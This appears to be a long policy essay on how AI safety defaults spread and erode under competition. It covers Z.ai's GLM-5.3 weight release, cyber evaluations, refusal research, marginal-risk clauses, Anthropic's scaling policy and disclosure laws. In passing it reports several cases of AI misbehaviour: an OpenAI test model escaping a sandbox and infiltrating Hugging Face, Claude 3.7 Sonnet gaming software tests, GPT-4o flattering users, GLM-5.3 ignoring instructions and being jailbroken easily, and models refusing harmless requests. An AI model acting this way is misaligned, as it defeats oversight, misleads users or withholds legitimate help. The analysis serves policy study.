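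Sources disagree about when the delay ended. noze gives 25 August, three days ahead of Z.ai's deadline, but 28 August is much more likely. On 29 August, IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026) reported that Z.ai had announced the download the previous evening, after two extra weeks of safety evaluation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* still listed the main model's weights as due in the week Z.ai released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, which TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August. The earlier date may be when Z.ai created the download page, before opening it, but this is a guess.

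### What Z.ai copied

There is good evidence that Z.ai followed the American example. It released GLM-5.2 without a delay but introduced a delay for GLM-5.3, after Anthropic and OpenAI had both restricted models with similar skills. It used OpenAI's term for its own programme, and Baptista and Chen thought its promise to widen access through a "consistent and responsible process" echoed Glasswing. Z.ai also presented the launch as a challenge to the way Anthropic restricted Mythos, so it had that example in mind.

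Z.ai had other reasons to be careful, or to look careful. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, and Z.ai was gaining customers among Western developers. Announcing that a model is too good at hacking for immediate release also advertises it. The same suspicion applies to Anthropic, although it gave up far more sales by keeping Mythos Preview off the market.

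Developers had already announced models before releasing their weights. Moonshot, for example, had launched Kimi K3 in July and promised the weights for the end of the month. Z.ai's stated reason for waiting was new, as Wagner's careful wording implies. Without that reason, a two-week wait would have looked like an ordinary release schedule.

The delay was also incomplete. GLM-5.3-Flash had quickly become popular on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai revealed what it was. Z.ai then released Flash's weights at least a day before the main model's, and Flash turned out to be capable of serious attacks too.

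*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of building exploits. Z.ai did not copy this permanent registration requirement, which was the most important part of the default. Its case is still one of the clearer examples of a Chinese developer adopting a default from American ones, although it restricted the weights for only a fortnight.

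Z.ai could do little in that fortnight. It described three layers of protection: software to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after downloading it. The security review in its licence applies only to some large hosting companies.

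### Tests after the release

On 17 September CAISI published an assessment that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own tests in Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the two models performed about equally well on this test.

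Fasano and colleagues also tested the safeguards in simulated attacks. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on the protected Claude models. GLM-5.3 therefore resisted at most 36% of these attempts, and only when users left its refusals in place. The French news site Le Fil IA (2026) reported that unrestricted copies were already circulating. For this level of hacking ability, the weakest-follower measure had fallen to roughly zero within a month of the release.

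Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells the kind of restricted product that GLM-5.3 undercuts, so it had reason to present GLM-5.3 as both powerful and poorly protected. The comparison of safeguards also favours the closed models because they have classifiers, as in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, but an attacker would face those classifiers too.

Other testers' results support the finding about ability. Le Fil IA reports that CAISI's results agreed with Anthropic's. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, an AI security company. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was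 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Attacks of this kind have also become cheap. Le Fil IA reports that Anthropic found Flash could build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A successful crime would cost more, because the attacker would still have to get a victim to open a malicious page and then avoid detection.

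### A lead of 143 days

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated earlier that summer how long such a lead would last. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) matched open-weight models with earlier closed models that performed about equally well, and measured the lag as the time between their release dates.

AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. In a longer test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

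AISI estimated from these results that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 also implies a lag of four months.

AISI considered the long test weaker evidence because there were fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because the results could not distinguish a lack of hacking skill from an inability to sustain a long task. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI had made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may have been slightly shorter.

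The lag mattered less because the models that lagged were cheaper to run. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did considerably worse on that test, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 soon repeated it, at least on Anthropic's exploit test. Z.ai released the model's weights about 4.7 months (143 days) after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is within AISI's range. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic had been more optimistic in May, expecting models at the level of Mythos to become widely available in 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3's weights came out 14 weeks later.

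Anthropic's restriction does not account for all 143 days. Z.ai had to train a comparable model whatever Anthropic did, and selling Mythos Preview to everyone would not have given Z.ai the weights. It would have let attackers try to misuse the model directly and let rivals train on its answers. The restriction therefore kept the capability from attackers until another developer offered it to them, and may have slowed rivals slightly.

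### What the defenders did with the time

By Anthropic's count, the defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In an earlier project with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, Anthropic's models had reported 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Developers have to confirm each report, decide how urgent it is, write a fix and distribute it, and the flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. Chmura had warned in April that repairs would become the bottleneck.

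Suppose a small team receives 500 valid reports on the first day and can fix 50 a month. After 4.7 months it will have fixed 235 and will have 265 left. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the speed of repair limits the value of a head start. If the reports stay private, attackers can't learn about the remaining flaws from them, but they can use an equally capable open model to find the same flaws.

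The approved defenders kept some of their advantage after 28 August. GLM-5.3 had caught up with the model Anthropic announced in April, but by then Glasswing's successor model, Mythos 5, was much better at building exploits. Continued access to the best model helps defenders find flaws that the open models miss, but it helps less with known flaws they haven't repaired. Chmura also points out that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to secure the whole system.

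Anthropic had acknowledged that securing critical infrastructure might take years. Chmura therefore expected Glasswing to give well-resourced organisations a temporary advantage, but not to restore lasting control. Large technology companies could join and had the staff to act on what they found. A hospital with two IT workers had to wait for its suppliers to fix their software before it could install the updates.

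### Z.ai's case for open defence

Z.ai based its argument for releasing GLM-5.3 on this inequality. It said open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few makers of closed models should not control those tools. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote on X. On a site launched that day, Z.ai reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. It also started Open Source Shield, a programme to check selected open-source projects for flaws and give their maintainers access to its models.

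The best evidence for Z.ai's position came from an accident at OpenAI. In July, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to GLM-5.2. Protections meant to stop attackers had hindered the victim of an attack. Trusted access could solve this problem for organisations that have already applied, but a company that has just discovered a break-in doesn't have time to apply.

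Researchers have similar trouble getting access. Hanna Foerster, who studies computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers offer special access for defensive research, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. These academics often discover what defenders need to prepare for.

However, much of what Z.ai promised small defenders does not require open weights. The company can run Open Source Shield on its own servers and vet the maintainers, as Anthropic does with its partners. Defenders need open weights if they can't send confidential code to another company or if they need a model that nobody can withdraw. The June order made withdrawal a practical concern. These are good reasons to have capable open models, but they don't show that defenders needed this one in August instead of several months later, after more repairs.

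Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall he doubted that American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading, and questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. He is probably right that one country's restrictions can't prevent the spread, but Glasswing was only supposed to gain time, and it did.

### How much danger the release added

OpenAI took the opposite view from Z.ai. On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI also competes with Z.ai, and its own model had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

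In July, the American and British governments' AI institutes had tested Kimi K3, then one of the strongest open models, on ExploitBench, with more reassuring results. It did not achieve full control on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged full control on 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* takes this as a sign that alarm about open models may exceed the threat.

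That conclusion was reasonable for Kimi K3 but did not hold for long. In Z.ai's own tests, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. Because the benchmark gives partial credit, a model can score 32% without ever completing an exploit, and the step from partial to complete exploits is what matters to an attacker. Anthropic's tests in September suggest that GLM-5.3 could complete exploits. A safety test of one open model therefore does not reliably predict the safety of the next, even when they are released only weeks apart.

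In an August post quoted by traeai, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, described GLM-5.3 as a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities. Blanco reports that by 6 October Lambert was pointing out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and that he argued this weakened the case for banning open models.

The absence of known attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, since cheap and reliable exploits might have led to a visible wave of break-ins within weeks. It is weak evidence about slower effects, because only 39 days had passed since the release and victims can seldom tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one. Criminals may also have trouble finding suitable targets or making money from break-ins, and a better model would not immediately solve either problem.

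## How competition loosens defaults, including the leader's

Z.ai restricted access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks, while Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. Each company had to weigh what the restriction cost against what it gained. A simple rule describes that choice for any safety default. A follower keeps the default when

*r* + *p* × *L* > *m*

where *r* is the reputation it gains by keeping the default (not the refusal rate *r*ᵢ used earlier), *p* is the chance that somebody punishes it for dropping the default, *L* is what the punishment would cost, and *m* is the profit from dropping it. The punishment might be a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a large customer.

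In an invented example, *r* = 2, *L* = 100 and *m* = 10, all in millions of dollars. The left side is 7 if *p* is 5%, so the company drops the default, and 12 if *p* is 10%, so the company keeps it. The decision changes at 8%, so a slightly different guess about enforcement can reverse it.

For someone who uploads an uncensored model anonymously, *r* and *p* are both close to zero, so even a tiny *m*, such as thanks from other users, is enough.

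The leader's behaviour matters mainly through *r*. A company looks careless if it lacks a protection that its best-known rival has, but much less so once the rival drops it. At *p* = 9%, the company in the example keeps the default if *r* is 2 (a total of 11) and drops it if *r* falls to 0 (a total of 9). One company dropping a default can therefore cause another to do the same, even if the law and customer demand don't change.

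The rule doesn't account for conviction. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use even though no plausible estimate of *r* would have justified the resulting losses in advance.

### How much users dislike refusals

Part of *m* is money saved. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. The rest of *m* is extra business, which depends on how much users mind the default.

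Users mind refusals a good deal. Stefan Pasch (2025) studied nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see two models' answers and choose the better one. Refusals on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary answers, and less often than replies saying the model was unable to do the task. Users were more forgiving when the request involved something illegal or when the refusal was detailed and fitted the question.

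How a model declines a request also affects how people react. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Mingqian Zheng and colleagues had 480 people rate 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that gave general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's motive made almost no difference to the ratings.

Many refusals are mistakes. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%. On OR-Bench, a larger test from 2024, models that refused toxic requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9. A developer that cuts refusals to annoy fewer users can therefore easily lose some useful ones too, unless it works to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

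Many users found Anthropic's Claude 2.1 preachy. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it admitted that earlier models had often refused unnecessarily, and reported that wrongful refusals on XSTest had fallen from 35% to 9%. The month before, Google's Gemini assistant had drawn racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers and declined some requests for pictures of white people. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people and conceded that the model had become far more cautious than intended.

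Some companies have made fewer refusals a selling point. xAI launched Grok in 2023 with a promise to answer "spicy" questions that other assistants rejected, and a service called Venice advertises uncensored models. But the uncensored variants that Sokhansanj counted had far fewer downloads than ordinary models. Most people apparently want an assistant that answers reasonable questions rather than everything. So *m* is probably large for removing unnecessary refusals and small for removing those that prevent serious harm, at least among mainstream customers.

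### What the large developers relaxed

OpenAI set the first defaults for mass-market chat assistants and has since loosened several of them. Google and Meta made their own changes in the same months.

| Date | Change | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | Reduced protection |
| February 2025 | OpenAI told its models to engage with controversial topics and removed many warnings from ChatGPT | Mostly corrected over-refusal |
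| March 2025 | OpenAI allowed realistic images of adult public figures unless they opt out | Reduced protection |
| March 2025 | OpenAI allowed hateful symbols in educational images and more requests about people's physical features | Mostly corrected over-refusal |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in its safety framework | Reduced protection |
| April 2025 | Meta said Llama 4 refused under 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% | Corrected over-refusal |

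The March changes came with a new image generator in ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. This is sensible, and it lets a history teacher get a picture with a swastika. The rule on public figures is harder to defend as a correction. DALL-E 3 declined to depict public figures by name, but now a politician who objects to fake pictures has to know about the opt-out and use it.

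Competition may have influenced these decisions. Grok had been making pictures of politicians since August 2024, and Google's executives mentioned a global contest for AI leadership when they revised the company's AI principles. Neither fact proves that a rival's looser standards caused the changes. President Trump had also just taken office, and his allies often accused technology companies of censorship.

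OpenAI's plans for adult content show the influence of *m* more directly. In August 2025 Altman cited the absence of a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT as an example of forgoing growth for the sake of users. Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI missed that date, postponed the feature again in March 2026 and then, the Financial Times reported, shelved it indefinitely. The feature would have removed a restriction that many adults find patronising. Its effect on protection would have depended on how well the age check kept out teenagers, whom the old default shielded from such material.

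A different kind of change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had been training models to decide whether to comply or refuse, largely by judging the user's intent. It replaced this with "safe completions", which concentrate on the answer. During training, the model's reward is roughly

reward = helpfulness × safety

A dangerous answer earns no reward however helpful it is, and a curt refusal earns little because it is unhelpful. The best strategy is to give whatever part of the answer is safe. Someone who asks how to ignite fireworks might get the safety rules and advice on finding a licensed professional, but no figures for the ignition circuit. OpenAI reported that the new models were more helpful and their remaining mistakes less severe. These were the company's own tests, but the result fits what Zheng and colleagues found about users. It suggests that a developer can address complaints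 about refusals without giving up much protection if it changes the training method rather than just making the model refuse less.

### Marginal-risk clauses

Some developers' safety frameworks include a marginal-risk clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if a rival has already released a similarly risky model without them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025 and found that at least six considered rivals' models in some way.

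| Company | What the framework allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, and would then press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI | Could lower its safeguards after rigorously confirming the rival's release, if overall risk did not rise meaningfully; had to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
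| Google DeepMind | Might reduce security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Counted a model as critical only if the feared attack would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Measured the help a model gave beyond existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Measured the help a model gave beyond existing research and tools, which might include other models |

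The clauses may have spread from one company to another. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", which the company broadened in October 2024. Google DeepMind added its own version in February 2025, and OpenAI added one in April. The timing is consistent with copying, but the non-profit METR had publicly recommended this sort of flexibility in 2023, so all three companies may have taken the idea from METR.

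The reasoning behind the clauses is that safeguards cost money and achieve little if an attacker can simply use somebody else's model. This amounts to using only the weakest-follower measure. Suppose a leader has 60% of all use and refuses 95% of harmful requests, a second company has 30% and also refuses 95%, and a third has 10% and refuses 50%. The use-weighted refusal rate is 90.5%. If the leader's own refusal rate drops to 55%, the use-weighted rate falls to 66.5%, and if the second company's does the same, it falls to 54.5%. The weakest-follower measure stays at 50% throughout, and both companies can truthfully say they are still more protective than the third.

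Williams and colleagues give several reasons why the loss matters. Attackers may not know which model is the most permissive, may find it hard to switch, or may combine two models with different strengths. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of people exposed. A company may also misjudge its rival. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a biological-risk threshold, and it would know even less about a rival's model.

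Small increases in risk can add up even if every company judges its own correctly. Suppose six companies loosen their safeguards in turn, and each regards a 5% rise in total risk as negligible. Each compares the new risk with the level that the previous company left behind. Total risk then rises by 34% (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34), although no company approved a rise of more than 5%. Measuring every change against the original level would prevent this, because the second company would see a rise of just over 10% and have to stop. The clauses that Williams and colleagues quote do not set a fixed baseline.

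Courts may not accept this reasoning, even though the frameworks allow it. Williams and colleagues compare it to the case of a worker who gets cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some legal systems would hold all five liable. A developer that recognised a risk and then weakened its protection against it would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. In the decision rule's terms, a company that relies on the clause may be underestimating *p* × *L*.

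### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Many people understood Anthropic's scaling policy as a promise to pause alone if necessary. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

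Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that it would then have to protect its weights against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone while the evidence on biological risk was still inconclusive, and expected outsiders to think Anthropic was raising a false alarm.

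GovAI notes that the old promise also gave staff a reason to avoid concluding that a model had crossed a threshold. But Karnofsky credits the same policy with creating pressure to improve. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on weapons questions without a very similar policy.

Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. GovAI describes the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic planned strong future safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. Now it plans weaker ones and will strengthen them in particular circumstances. For models able to automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, it promises to delay as needed in two situations:

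- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, for as long as it believes its lead is significant.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is when a pause would set Anthropic back the most. In April, Anthropic added a note that it might also consider pausing in other circumstances. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July, retained both promises.

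Critics worried less about the reasoning than about whether Anthropic's commitments could still be trusted. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees explicitly saying that outsiders should hold the company to the policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he would probably have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, according to a separate LessWrong thread on the change.

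Karnofsky argues in Anthropic's defence that it could always revise the policy and had an escape clause, which was in a footnote. He accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment. His argument is a better response to the charge that Anthropic broke a binding rule than to the charge that it misled people.

Researchers at GovAI came to support the change on balance, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They still worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like Anthropic's new Risk Reports. They also thought that a company that believes only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, made a harsher version of this point in Axios' *Safety guardrails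 loosen as AI rivalries grows*. He blamed AI companies for the race because, he said, they had stalled the laws that might have prevented it.

The change took effect on the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military uses. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the ultimatum probably didn't cause it. That same week, Anthropic dropped a promise about future models but refused to drop two limits on its current ones. Competition affected the two differently because Anthropic might have lost its place at the frontier if it had paused while competitors continued, whereas the military limits must have seemed, before the designation, to put only part of its business at risk.

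### Two models of a race

Formal models can show which conditions make competition dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined several teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

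Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team can win by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting safety is therefore the better choice whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, and the leader has to stay at or below that level to win:

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

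With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster drops to 50%. If enmity is no greater than the lead, the leader chooses full safety. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead follows much the same logic.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams to a race to build AI can increase the danger, and so can giving the teams more information about who is ahead. The second finding counts against asking developers to publish their models' capabilities, but it depends on the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, that any added safety slows a team down, and that only the winner's system can do harm. Chat assistants fit these assumptions poorly, because several companies sell similar products and release new ones every few months.

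Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, modelled something closer to that market. Two identical firms each decide whether to release a product now or test it first and release it later. Each product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns a firm 1 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it a liability *F*. The expected profit from releasing immediately, counting only the first period, is

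*E* = (1 − λ) − λ*F*

If λ is 20% and *F* is 4.5, then *E* is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so an early release loses money at first. But a firm that releases first and proves safe keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, when its rival arrives. If testing is perfect, the gain from going first is

*G* = δ × *S* × (*k* − ½)

where *S* is the chance that both products are safe and δ is the weight on later profits. The table uses *S* = 0.72 and δ = 1.

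| First firm's later share (*k*) | Gain from going first (*G*) | What the firms do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.036 | Both test first |
| 60% | 0.072 | Both test first or both release early, depending on what each expects of the other |
| 70% | 0.144 | Both release early |

A firm that releases early alone bears the whole loss of 0.1, so it will do this only if *G* is above 0.1. If its rival also releases early, they split the market and the loss, and a *G* above 0.05 is enough. In the middle row, each firm may release early only because it fears its rival will. In both of the lower rows, the firms would earn more in total if both tested first.

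Competition can also delay releases. Suppose the products are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. Each firm can then learn about its own product by watching the other's. Let λ be 28%, let tests detect 72% of unsafe products, and keep *k* at 60% and the other values as before. The model gives these expected profits:

- If both release early, each earns 0.09.
- If both wait, each earns about 0.06.
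- If only one releases early, it loses about 0.11 and the firm that waits earns about 0.29.

Each firm prefers to let the other take the risk, so both wait, although they would earn more if both released early. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, judging by the firms' profits, but the public may be better off. They find that when an unsafe product would do great harm to society, it is usually best if neither firm releases early.

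The early-release result holds only if the first firm has a strong advantage and the tests are fairly good but firms are tempted to skip them. The delay result holds only if products are similar and tests are weaker. Both results assume that release quickly reveals whether a product is safe and that a firm can withdraw an unsafe one without further harm. Nobody can withdraw downloaded weights, so the model overstates the benefit of learning from an open-weight release.

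For a single firm, private and public incentives match when *L*, the firm's liability in the decision rule, equals the harm to society divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is consumers' benefit as a multiple of the firm's profit. If the harm is 90 and *C* is 2, *L* should be 30. Laws can move *L* or *p* towards such a level, but firms racing each other may still release too early.

### When caution pays

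Competition sometimes speeds up repairs. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, users soon posted examples of ChatGPT flattering them and praising terrible ideas. Altman promised fixes that weekend, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. That spring, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated to make software pass tests, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. In May Anthropic advertised its next models as 65% less likely to take such shortcuts. Both faults irritated paying customers, but customers are much less likely to notice a weaker safeguard against biological weapons.

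Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also includes the reverse of a marginal-risk clause. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so. GovAI encouraged other companies to make a similar promise. But the promise doesn't cover protections that would cost Anthropic more than they cost the competitor, and it doesn't commit Anthropic to delaying a release until it has caught up.

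Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model anyway. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that the company wanted time to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news.

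One day's share price is weak evidence that caution pays, especially since Anthropic was facing mounting criticism from safety advocates and had an unusual amount of reputation to regain. Reports also differ on what it delayed. Johnson and Nolan describe a delay to the release, as does Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training. A company that delays a release but keeps training loses some sales but very little of its technical lead. Amodei said he could extend the delay in January if he was not satisfied with the progress on safety and security. A longer delay would better test whether customers and investors reward caution, because rivals would have time to release competing models.

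## How laws, hosting sites and payment firms make defaults binding

Anthropic chose to delay its model and can end the delay at any time. A law requiring a practice removes that freedom, both from the company that started the practice and from followers that never wanted it. In the decision rule, the law raises *p*, the chance of being punished for dropping a default, and *L*, the loss from that punishment. Payment firms and hosting sites can have the same effect without a law.

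### From custom to duty

Courts can turn a voluntary practice into a duty on their own. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that American judges often look at an industry's customs when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, but that following custom is not a complete defence. In 1932 an appeals court held a tugboat company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radio receivers to pick up the forecast. Most tugs had none at the time, but receivers cost very little compared with the cargo. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owners who had installed them "were right, and the others too slack".

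By the same reasoning, a court could fault an AI developer for leaving out a cheap filter that the first deployer already used. It is unclear how far judges will apply this reasoning to AI, so a company can't easily plan for it.

California's legislature was unusually open in crediting company practice when it passed SB 53, its law on the most capable AI models, in September 2025. In its findings, it said that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently.

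### Three disclosure laws

The European Union, California and New York now have similar rules on what developers must publish.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Start date | Open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market | Document the model; for the most advanced models, also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents | August 2025 | Exempt from most of the documentation if the licence is free and open, but not if the model is among the most advanced |
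| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | January 2026 | No exemption |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same developers | Similar duties, plus disclosures filed with the state | January 2027 | No exemption |

The EU's code of practice offers one way to comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety chapter applies only to the few that make the most advanced ones. Companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the code is voluntary and that OpenAI signed it. Meta refused to sign in 2025 but must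 still obey the Act. The EU can enforce these rules from August 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

Much of the safety chapter resembles what companies were already doing. A signatory must write a framework that defines risk tiers by a model's capabilities, as Anthropic's safety levels did in 2023. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each advanced model's risks and safeguards, with much of the same information as a system card.

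California's law matches earlier practice even more closely. A developer can meet the reporting duty by putting the required information in a system card or model card, and the statute uses both terms. That information includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses, which would have fitted into the template that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for a smile detector.

New York moved its law closer to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the legislature adopted California's threshold for a large developer, $500 million in annual revenue. The legislature also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026. The law lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes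 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York could eventually require more than California does.

The two state laws require a developer to have a framework but let it decide most of the content. In California, a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, but it can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less, since a vague promise is hard to break. The laws will probably do much more to spread the practice of publishing a framework than to spread any particular safeguard.

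The state laws may not last either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The White House has since proposed a single federal standard to replace the states' rules on AI development.

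### Labelling duties

The EU requires developers of generative AI to mark its text, images, sound and video as artificial in a form that software can read. The duty has covered new systems since 2 August 2026 and older ones since 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Company standards such as C2PA and SynthID already marked output this way, so the law mostly extends an existing practice to developers that had not adopted it.

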